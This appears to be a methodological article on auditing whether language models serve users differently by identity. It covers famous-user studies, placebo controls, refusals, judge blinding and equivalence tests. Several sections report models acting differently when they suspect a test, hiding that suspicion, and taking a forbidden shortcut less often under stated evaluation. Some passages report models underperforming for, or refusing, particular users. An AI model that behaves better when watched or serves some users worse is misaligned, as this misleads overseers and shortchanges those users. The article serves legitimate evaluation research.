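| Famous AI people | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, an AI safety organisation | MIRI |
| Twins | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI | MIRI |
| Ordinary users | Kyle Joffrion | Student | Gmail |
| Celebrities from outside AI | Christian Klien | Racing driver | Gmail |

Each twin has the employer of one famous AI person and the invented name of one ordinary user. Let A be the average result for the famous AI people, U for the twins, G for the ordinary users and C for the celebrities. The difference between famous AI people and ordinary users then splits into two parts:

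A − G = (A − U) + (U − G)

The first part, A − U, isolates recognition, because the name changes from unknown to famous while the employer stays the same. The second, U − G, isolates affiliation, because only the employer changes. The celebrity comparison, C − G, tests the effect of fame in general. If Claude reacted to any famous user, C − G would be about as large as A − U.

The contrasts are a little less clean than the formulas suggest. An ordinary user's memory file gives a job ("student"), whereas a twin's gives an organisation. A famous person's name may also suggest a different gender or ethnicity from the twin's, though averaging over 70 pairs should reduce this effect. Zhong and colleagues also ran a separate condition using published e-mail addresses, which they found for 59 of the famous AI people. Most of those addresses do not belong to the person's current employer, so only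 the addresses that the researchers constructed from the employer's domain match the twins'.

### What Claude did differently

There were four tasks of about 100 items each, and the items were the same for every identity. In the first task, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question but did not attempt it. In the third, it graded an assistant's response from 1 to 10, and in the fourth, it received requests that might be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

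When the stated user was a famous AI person, Claude's results showed small but highly significant average shifts from those for ordinary users. Its confidence about its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving the hard questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. The share of trials in which it reasoned before stating its confidence was 4 percentage points higher. The twins' results moved in the same direction but by less, so affiliation accounts for part of the shift and recognition for the rest.

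A few individuals produced much larger shifts than the averages. The largest overall were for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. With Askell as the user, Claude's confidence about its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues put the drop in confidence at nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary users' average, which agrees with their noise estimates. Among ordinary users, lasting differences between identities had a standard deviation of 0.44 points and sampling noise had one of 0.45. Together these give √(0.44² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.63, and 5.0 is about eight times that.

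On the borderline requests, Claude refused the famous people in AI outright about as often as it refused everyone else. But its responses showed noticeably more suspicion of some of them and less of others, and a group average would have hidden these differences.

Fame in general does not seem to explain the drop in confidence. In a run with Claude's reasoning switched off, the shift for the celebrities was close to zero (+0.24 points), while the shifts for the famous AI people were −1.07 with constructed addresses and −1.26 with published ones. Comparing the famous AI people only with ordinary users could not have ruled out that Claude becomes less confident with any user it recognises.

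The celebrities are still an imperfect match for the AI people. To measure recognition, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer a user who asked what it knew about them, and another model checked the reply for specific achievements. Given a name and a background, Claude recalled such achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of famous users. But it sometimes hedged, for example by giving the facts in case the user was Nico Rosberg the racing driver. When it had only an e-mail address, it hedged less about AI people with an address at their employer. A model can recall a racing driver's achievements without confidently identifying him as the person using a coding agent from a Gmail account. An auditor should therefore match the share of confident identifications as well as the share of correct facts.

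The celebrities also included many minor ones. Zhong and colleagues rated 20 of the 70 as highly recognisable to a language model, 23 as moderately recognisable and 27 as hardly recognisable. Comparing only the 20 best-known celebrities with equally well-known people in AI would be a stricter test.

### The comparison across 24 models

To find out whether other models behave similarly, the researchers tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They compared it with four controls: two invented women, each once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. This run used 200 items per task and a plain system prompt that stated who the user was. The table compares Askell with the Gmail versions, and the last column applies a correction for testing 24 models:

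| Outcome | Models with a lower result for Askell | Significantly lower after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence about own conduct | 22 | 16 |
| Grade for a quoted response | 21 | 13 |
| Grade for a response shown as the model's own earlier turn | 22 | 12 |

No model shifted significantly in the other direction. The pattern is therefore not unique to Claude, but these counts don't isolate the effect of recognition. Askell differs from the Gmail controls in both fame and employer, so the figures correspond to A − G. The two Anthropic addresses give the affiliation part of that difference, and Zhong and colleagues report that many models reacted significantly to the employer alone, though less strongly and less consistently. None of the four controls is famous, so the comparison controls for affiliation but not salience. A celebrity with an ordinary address would have been a useful fifth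 control.

Askell was also a natural choice only for Claude. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the famous AI people again lowered its confidence, by 1.39 points with constructed addresses and 1.64 with published ones. But Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect, and Askell ranked 45th. The second-largest effect came from a twin, an invented person with an address at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, so a large shift evidently doesn't require a famous name. An auditor should therefore measure recognition and other kinds of salience again for each model, since a control that matches the target in one may not match it in another.

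### How far the results reach

Zhong and colleagues picked the 70 famous AI people by hand and deliberately favoured safety researchers, who make up 23 of them, so the average of −1.4 points would probably be different for a random sample of well-known people in AI. The ranking of individuals is more informative. Safety researchers are 8 per cent of the 280 identities but hold all of the top five places and eight of the top ten. Since most of the other famous AI people were also prominent, this suggests that something about safety work matters beyond fame, although Claude might also have more information about the safety researchers.

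The researchers also used pilot results to choose the tasks. They tried several with a few identities and scaled up those that showed a signal. They dropped some others, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They chose the two Sonnet models because their pilot effects were among the largest. The shifts in the main run came from new data, so this selection doesn't make them spurious, but it does prevent the study from estimating how often a user's identity affects a model's work in general.

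According to the researchers, the tasks without a signal mostly consisted of fairly objective questions that Sonnet already answered almost perfectly. Clearer criteria weakened the effect in grading too. Telling the model to be objective narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Three of four detailed marking schemes written by other models closed it, as did one of the published schemes.

Two of the four tasks used self-reports, which is perhaps the most important limit for an auditor of service quality. A model that reports a lower chance of solving a problem may solve it just as often. These self-estimates are a weak guide to ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on an index of general capability. Lower confidence could also be more accurate, so an auditor can't tell from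 the direction of the shift whether anyone received worse service.

The effect on self-reports appears across a range of questions. Zhong and colleagues replaced the question about confidence with 20 alternatives, such as whether the model would change its answer under pressure and how comfortable it felt giving that answer. Self-reports shifted significantly on 15 of the 21 questions, including the original, generally towards hesitation and self-doubt.

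### Suspicion of a test

The celebrity control leaves another explanation open. A message from an AI safety researcher may look like part of an evaluation, while one from a racing driver doesn't. If Claude is more hesitant when it recognises a test, the researcher's name could make it hesitant even if it has no particular attitude towards the researcher.

One experiment shows how easily a description of the user can raise this suspicion. The researchers took 32 of the twins at leading AI companies and varied one sentence about their work. The user worked on routing requests between servers in one version, built capability benchmarks in another, and tested Claude for misaligned behaviour in the third. The third description lowered Claude's confidence by 3.82 points on average, more than twice the average shift for famous names. It also made Claude much more likely to mention a test. For some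 of these invented users, Claude's reasoning referred to an evaluation in 48 per cent of responses, compared with 1.5 per cent in the transcripts the researchers checked from the main run.

With reasoning switched off, the profession's effect shrank to −1.70 points, or 45 per cent of its original size, whereas the famous names kept 80 to 83 per cent of theirs. More of the profession's effect therefore seems to depend on explicit reasoning, which makes a stated profession a poor substitute for a famous name. It may still be a good control for the model's suspicion that it is being tested. For example, an audit of how a model treats a safety researcher could use a control user who builds capability benchmarks at the same company, because that job suggests testing but not alignment work.

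Zhong and colleagues conclude that too few responses mentioned the user or a test to drive the main results, and a simple calculation supports this conclusion. Such mentions appeared in at most 7 of every 100 responses for any combination of identity and task they checked. To lower average confidence by 5 points, those 7 responses would have to average about 70 points below the rest. The gap can't exceed 50 points, because the researchers converted each stated confidence to a scale from 50 to 100.

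This argument covers only what appears in the reasoning. For Claude, the researchers could read summaries of the reasoning but not the full text, and some responses had no reasoning at all. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude Opus:

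| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without prompting | 11.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought that the newer model was less aware of tests. *User awareness in frontier models* similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user or a test in under 2 per cent of cases, yet their behaviour shifted significantly with the user's identity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its counts of such remarks as a lower bound. Asking the model afterwards has its own weakness, since the question may prompt a suspicion that was absent during the task.

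Researchers have tried to use a model's internal activity to detect when it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) could use the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts fairly well. But the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report using a tool that translates internal activity into words to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation without mentioning it.

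Such tools probably cannot yet rule out that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Using the symbol as ground truth, they tried to predict it from the model's internal activity with three families of methods, and none did so reliably. A negative result from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that an identity raised no suspicion.

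### Whether suspicion matters, and how to control it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success on safety tests. Telling them what the evaluation measured did shift their success substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

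The effect can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and chose this line because it had been the most telling in earlier tests. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

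Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. An auditor of user identities needs to know both, because a model that suspects a test could be more careful with a controversial user, which would hide worse treatment. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

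Since neither a model's reasoning nor its internal activity settles the matter, an auditor can vary the suspicion directly. One way is to run the target and its control twice, once as usual and once with an added line that describes the same test to both. Suppose answers to the lobbyist are 4 points less accurate than answers to the undertaker without the line, and 1 point less accurate with it. Unequal suspicion would then plausibly explain much of the gap. If the gap stayed at 4 points, suspicion would be a less likely explanation.

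The line should state what the test measures, because Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the fact of being tested. Without a stated purpose, the model might treat the lobbyist's prompt as a test of ethics and the undertaker's as a test of arithmetic. The purpose should be neutral, such as "This test measures arithmetic", because a line about fair treatment could remove the bias that the auditor wants to measure. Even a neutral line may make the model more careful with every user, so a smaller gap does not prove that suspicion caused the original one.

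### Overmatching

A control can also resemble the target too closely. If the control shares the feature that causes the model to treat the target differently, it receives the same treatment and the comparison shows no difference. Epidemiologists call a similar mistake overmatching.

Suppose that a model serves users worse if they work for industries that damage public health. In the invented example from the beginning, its accuracy was 77 per cent for the librarian, 75 for the undertaker and 74 for the tobacco lobbyist. An auditor who wants a closer match might replace the undertaker with a lobbyist for a whisky distillery, who is as rare and controversial as the tobacco lobbyist. If accuracy for the distillery's lobbyist is also 74 per cent, the targeted effect appears to be zero, because the model serves both lobbyists worse for the same reason.

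The distillery's lobbyist would be the right control for the narrower claim that the model singles out tobacco among harmful industries. The auditor therefore has to state the suspected cause before choosing the control, then match everything else. "The model is biased against tobacco lobbyists" is too vague, because the cause could be tobacco, lobbying or harm to health, and each would need a different control.

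In the study of famous users, the twins are a good control for the claim that Claude reacts to particular people. They would be overmatched for the claim that Claude treats staff of AI organisations differently, because they work for the same organisations as the famous users. The ordinary users are the better comparison for that claim. Similarly, another famous safety researcher would be an overmatched control for Askell if Claude is reacting to a reputation for safety work, even though the two might be almost equally recognisable.

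Salience itself can cause real harm. If a model gives worse answers to people with rare names, a control with an equally rare name will remove the measured difference, but small ethnic groups, whose names are often rare, will still get worse answers than most users. An auditor may also be studying test suspicion itself, for instance to find out whether a model behaves better for users who look like evaluators. Making every user look like an evaluator would then remove the effect.

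An auditor who is unsure of the cause can include both a distant control, such as the undertaker, and a close one, such as the distillery's lobbyist. The undertaker might be at 75 per cent and the tobacco lobbyist at 74. If the distillery's lobbyist was also at 74, that would suggest that the model was reacting to something the two lobbyists share. If it was at 75 instead, that would suggest a reaction to tobacco, provided that the audit was large enough to measure a difference of 1 point.

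## Testing a target identity against many controls

A gap of 1 point between the tobacco lobbyist and the undertaker may not be unusual, since any two identities are likely to differ a little. An auditor can check this by repeating the measurement for many harmless identities. If accuracy for 39 ordinary occupations ranges from 73 to 78 per cent, 74 per cent for the lobbyist is unremarkable, but it would be unusually low if the range were 76 to 78.

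### Ranking the target among placebos

Let m be the number of placebo identities and b the number whose effects are at least as large as the target's. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

If the model doesn't treat the target differently from the m placebo identities, the target's effect is one of m + 1 interchangeable effects and is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it ranks first is 1/(m + 1), and the chance that it ranks first or second is 2/(m + 1). With 39 placebos, if a lobbyist gets worse answers than all of them, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. If two placebos get answers at least as bad as the lobbyist's, the p-value is 3/40, or 0.075. An auditor who doesn't know whether to expect better or worse answers can rank all 40 identities by their distance from the overall median.

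Using b/m, the share of placebos that match or exceed the target, gives a p-value of zero whenever the target ranks first. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, describe this as a common mistake in genetics. With 1,000 random reshufflings of the data for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

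The number of placebos limits how small the p-value can be. With one placebo, it cannot be below 0.5, and with fewer than 19, it cannot be as low as 0.05. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) describes the same limit in economics, where researchers compare one treated unit, such as a state with a new law, with untreated ones. Economists often discard controls that fit poorly, which raises the smallest possible p-value.

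### Several targets at once

An auditor who tests ten targets at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the model treats none of the targets differently. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.005. This requires at least 199 placebos, which make the smallest possible p-value 1/200 = 0.005. All ten targets can share the same placebos. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. But with 39 placebos it could never detect a lone unusual target among the ten, because no p-value could be below 0.025.

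The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor makes, not just the ones that look interesting afterwards. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models' decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients varied with names that suggested race and gender. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a significant difference after correction. The count would be six under the literal wording of the original plan, which would have counted some data twice, and three under a stricter correction. The researchers disclosed the change of plan and the alternatives, so readers can see how much the count depends on the choice of analysis.

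A search through many individuals needs far more controls. Zhong and colleagues compared 70 famous people in AI with 70 ordinary users. A rank test with 70 controls can't give a p-value below 1/71, or 0.014. Singling out one of 70 people would require a threshold of about 0.0007, and therefore at least 1,399 controls. They instead measured distance from the ordinary users' average in standard deviations, which was nearly eight for Amanda Askell. If the effects of ordinary users follow a bell curve, chance would practically never produce such a distance. Without that assumption, up to one identity in 64 could lie that far from the average.

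### When placebos are a fair comparison

The rank test assumes that, without a targeted effect, the target and the placebos would be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their effects would be equally likely. Random assignment would guarantee this, but auditors don't pick a target such as "tobacco lobbyist" at random from a list of occupations. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) calls the corresponding assumption in economics "admittedly unrealistic".

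The assumption can fail when identities differ in salience. If the lobbyist ranks first when compared with 39 ordinary occupations, the low p-value shows that the lobbyist is unusual in that set, but not why. A set of 39 equally striking occupations would be a better comparison.

The auditor also has to measure every identity with the same questions and the same number of samples. An effect estimated from fewer samples varies more by chance, so it is more likely to rank at the top.

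In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the typical difference between two runs of one prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers picked at random. If the groups don't differ and the noise is normally distributed, the expected ratio is 2.25. An auditor who picks the worst-treated of ten targets and compares it with a typical placebo makes a similar mistake.

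### Questions, samples and identities

A measured effect depends on which questions the auditor happened to ask, which answers the model happened to give, and which harmless identities the auditor happened to choose. Suppose that the auditor asks n questions, with K samples of each, for the target and for m placebos. The variance of the difference between the target and the average placebo is then

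(1 + 1/m) × (τ² + ω²/n + σ²/(nK))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the lasting effects of harmless identities, ω describes how much one identity's effect varies between questions, and σ describes how much repeated answers to the same question vary. Extra samples shrink only the last term. The table uses 1,000 questions and invented values of 1.5, 10 and 30 percentage points for τ, ω and σ:

| Placebos | Samples per question | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
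|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 200,000 | 2.2 |
| 39 | 1 | 40,000 | 1.8 |

Using thirty-nine placebos gives a more precise comparison than taking a hundred samples from one placebo, and requires a fifth as many answers. The auditor can also estimate τ, which is impossible with a single placebo. Even with unlimited placebos, questions and samples, an error of 1.5 points would remain, because the wording of the target identity may affect the answers separately from the identity itself. Stating the target identity in several ways reduces this error.

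Extra samples still help when the model's own randomness is large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, this randomness usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does.

Treating every answer as independent evidence makes the results look too precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for many questions being about the same passage. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that ordinary standard errors, which ignore the choice of prompt wording and scoring model, were 53 to 70 per cent too small. More data made the confidence intervals less reliable, presumably because the intervals narrowed while the ignored errors stayed the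 same. Ignoring the choice of names can cause the same problem. Morla and colleagues used five names per group, and acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names.

### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose that the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80 to 78 per cent, at the usual threshold of 0.05. If every answer is to a different question, the number of answers needed in each condition is about

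n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, and the 0.02 is the drop. Using the slightly larger variance at 78 per cent for the second condition raises the result to about 6,500. Detecting a drop of 1 point would take about four times as many answers, and using a threshold of 0.005 would take about 70 per cent more.

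Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the number of questions needed, because a hard question is usually hard in both. If 6 per cent of answers change from right to wrong and 4 per cent from wrong to right, about 1,950 questions are enough.

Pairing works only if every identity gets the same questions. In a side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, rewording the instructions seemed to make models rate Black job applicants about 0.3 standard deviations lower than White ones. But the schedule had accidentally matched Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared Black and White applicants with the same applications, the effect almost disappeared.

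### A second task as a control

Placebo identities don't show whether the target identity worsens the model's work in general or only on the suspect task. A negative-control task, on which the suspected mechanism could not act, can help to separate the two. The auditor compares the two gaps:

D = (target − control on the suspect task) − (target − control on the negative-control task)

Suppose that the auditor suspects a model only of giving lobbyists wrong answers about smoking, and finds these accuracies:

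| Task | Undertaker | Lobbyist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about smoking | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Arithmetic | 75 | 74 | −1 |

This difference in differences is −6 − (−1) = −5 points. A general disturbance would explain 1 point of the 6-point gap on smoking, and the other 5 would be specific to smoking.

The calculation assumes that a general disturbance would lower scores by the same number of points on both tasks. That is unlikely if the arithmetic is so easy that the model gets 99 per cent right under any conditions, so the tasks should be about equally difficult. If the bias against lobbyists also affects arithmetic, the subtraction removes part of the real effect. The result is also noisier, because it combines four averages instead of two. Without pairing, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 12,600 answers for each condition on each task.

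### Negative controls for simulated users

A question can also be a negative control if the treatment could not change its answer. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, applied this idea to experiments in which a language model plays the user. They gave each simulated user an age and a sex, then presented the same user with two versions of a treatment. In one experiment, the user read a statement for or against prioritizing border security. In two others, the user talked to a chatbot that praised or criticized a book or a film.

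Afterwards they asked for the user's race, citizenship and political party, among other things. A real person's race would not depend on which statement they had just read. If the simulated user's race does, the model is playing different people in the two conditions, and any difference in their opinions may come from that. Lin and colleagues measured this drift with the total variation distance:

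TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 0)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. If 60 per cent of simulated users are Democrats in one version and 45 per cent in the other, and the rest are Republicans, the distance is 0.15.

Most models drifted substantially. Adding details to the user's description often reduced the drift, but general details such as income and region sometimes increased it at first. Details related to the subject of the experiment, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it more reliably.

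The distances are partly due to chance, because they can't be negative and so random differences don't average out to zero. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, two identical conditions would differ by about 0.10 on average with the 30 trials per user that Lin and colleagues ran for most models, and by about 0.25 with the 5 trials they ran for Gemini 3 Flash. Running the same version twice and comparing the results would show how much difference to expect from chance. Some of the survey questions are also doubtful controls. Race is a safer choice than the question about the priority of fighting terrorism, because a statement that mentions national security could change a real person's answer to that question.

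An identity audit needs this kind of check if a model plays the user over several turns, because the simulated lobbyist might get worse answers just from asking vaguer questions than the simulated undertaker.

### Checking that the audit could find an effect

A planted disparity, like those in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, is a positive control. To plant one, the auditor could instruct the model to make mistakes for librarians, then check whether librarians stand out in the ranking. Replacing 2 per cent of the librarians' answers with wrong ones would give more control over the size of the effect, but would test only the statistical analysis. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) also hid the planted flaws from the auditor and fixed the rules for judging the auditor's report before any run.

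The planted effect should be about as large as the one in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran reliably recovered planted disparities of 0.25 and 0.50, but their estimates for 0.05 and 0.10 were compatible with zero. The published effects they wanted to check were below 0.10, so recovering the larger disparities is little evidence that the audit could have detected effects that small.

A positive control also applies only to the settings in which the auditor ran it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model fine-tuned on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the two models acted in their own interest about equally often, so an audit in that setting would have missed the change.

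### Refusals

An auditor who scores only the questions that the model answers can get the direction of an effect wrong if refusals depend on the user's identity. Suppose that a model answers easy questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 60 per cent of the time. It answers all of the undertaker's questions, half of which are hard, but refuses to answer 30 of the lobbyist's hard questions:

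| | Undertaker | Lobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 75 | 57 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 75 per cent | 81 per cent |

The lobbyist gets 18 fewer correct answers but seems to receive better service. The auditor should report refusals for each identity and count them as failures when measuring how well the model serves the user. A separate comparison of the 70 questions the model answered for both users would show equal accuracy, so refusals explain the whole gap.

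*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this problem in bias tests that remove refusals before scoring. It documents uneven refusals in one model, though its comparison of nationalities has a weakness, because prompts about North Koreans may trigger refusals related to sanctions. Refusals can also be indirect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that requests for clarification were concentrated in prompts that explicitly stated the user's identity. It counts these requests as soft refusals because the user doesn't get the requested help.

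### Hiding the identity from the judge

Auditors often use another language model to score long answers. If this judge sees the user's identity, a difference in scores may come from the judge instead of the audited model. Judges do react to labels about who wrote a text. In one experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that credited a research proposal to the judge itself or to another model raised its scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

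A judge's explanations don't reliably show whether a stated identity influenced it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that an author's stated age influenced judges, although their explanations almost never mentioned it. It also reports that two judges mentioned ethnicity in 25 and 46 per cent of their explanations but showed essentially no consistent preference based on it.

A judge's errors cancel out of a comparison only if they are the same in both conditions, so the auditor should remove the identity from everything the judge reads. This includes phrases in the answer such as "in your work as a lobbyist". If another model can still guess the user's identity from the edited answers, the blinding has failed. The auditor can then measure the judge's bias by attaching different identities to the same answer. Blinding is harder in an audit of tone, because the auditor may want to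 score how an answer refers to the user.

### Testing for equality

As with paraphrases, a non-significant difference between two identities does not show that the model treats them equally. For example, *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) found no evidence that changing a name affected a search model more than changing a number or an invented word. It had only five pairs in each condition, so it does not claim that the effects are equal.

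An equivalence test can support such a claim. Before the audit, the auditor chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the auditor can conclude that the true difference is within the margin when

−Δ < d − 1.645 × SE and d + 1.645 × SE < Δ

In other words, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie between −Δ and Δ. With a margin of 2 points, three audits might give these results:

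| Difference | Standard error | 90 per cent interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.7 to +0.7 | No | Yes |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 to +2.0 | No | Not established |
| −1.2 | 0.4 | −1.9 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The second audit is inconclusive, and the third found a real difference that is smaller than the margin. If the true difference is zero and accuracy is 80 per cent, an audit needs about 6,900 independent answers per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points.

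Vohra and Ravikiran used the size of a published effect, 0.067 positions in a ranking of four candidates, as their margin. With their first hiring data, they could exclude only penalties larger than 0.174 positions. After they collected more rankings, that limit fell to 0.052, so they could rule out a penalty of the published size in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage. They disclosed that they had seen the first estimate before deciding to collect more data, a decision that is better made in advance.

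### What to decide in advance

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down:

- the claim, with the suspected cause and the expected direction of the effect;
- every wording of the target identity, the full list of controls, and the rule for excluding any of them;
- the questions, the number of samples, the model version, and the temperature and reasoning settings;
- the main measure, and how refusals and requests for clarification count towards it;
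- what the judge will see, and how to check the blinding;
- every planned comparison, the correction for multiple tests and the threshold;
- the negative-control task, and the size of the planted effect;
- the equivalence margin, and when data collection will stop.

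## Claims that models serve some groups of users worse

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) reported in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that language models gave less accurate answers to users who had little education or poor English, or who lived outside the United States. The word "targeted" implies that the models treated these users differently from other users who also described themselves.

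The study is now mostly of historical interest because its three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, date from the first half of 2024, although a revised version appeared in March 2026. It is still useful because it included several kinds of biography, and comparing them shows how much of the result could be due to distraction.

The researchers put a short first-person biography above each multiple-choice question and used the question alone as the control. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A response that chose none of the options counted as a refusal and lowered the accuracy score.

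The main experiment used four user biographies. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy is from a small town in Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei comes from a small village in Russia and spends his days fishing. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for Jimmy and Alexei than with no biography. But the four users differ in name, sex, country, occupation, hobbies and grammar, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

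### What distraction can explain

In a follow-up experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and the same hobbies. In another, they compared users from the United States, Iran and China. The highly educated biographies in that experiment came from real PhD students' web pages, with the names and institutions changed. The researchers found no suitable pages for less educated users, so they generated those biographies with a language model and edited them. These are the percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

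| Biography | Origin of the text | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| Highly educated, three countries (6 biographies) | People | 89.1–90.8 | 91.3–95.7 |
| Less educated, three countries (6 biographies) | Language model | 73.7–76.7 | 79.8–92.3 |
| American pair: highly educated | Language model | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American pair: less educated | Language model | 74.3 | 91.7 |
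| Iranian pair: highly educated | Language model | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian pair: less educated | Language model | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Llama 3 lost at least 11 points with every biography in the matched pairs, including those of highly educated users, and it did better for the less educated American than for the highly educated one. These results contradict what the rows for three countries suggest when taken alone, which is that Llama 3 served less educated users about 15 points worse. Llama 3 refused too rarely for refusals to account for the losses.

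The pattern looks like a general reaction to the generated biographies rather than to education. Added text alone doesn't explain it, because the human-written biographies did not lower scores. Length may be part of the reason, since one human-written biography has 36 words, while the generated one for Jimmy has about 110 and includes fishing, hunting, car repairs and wood carving. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic differences between the two kinds of biography, but that is hard to reconcile with Llama 3's scores for highly educated users, which were 89 to 91 per cent with human-written biographies and 67 and 77 per cent with generated ones.

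Distraction explains much less of Claude's behaviour. The generated biographies of highly educated users lowered its SciQ score by at most 1.5 points. The less educated Iranian's biography lowered it by 26.3 points, 25.5 more than the highly educated Iranian's. On TruthfulQA, Claude's scores with these two biographies differed by 11.1 points.

The evidence that education alone has an effect is weaker for the American pair of biographies, whose scores differed by about 2.4 points on each test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested each biography against the control but not against the other biography in its pair. If each TruthfulQA score comes from 817 independent answers, the standard error of the difference on that test is about 2 points.

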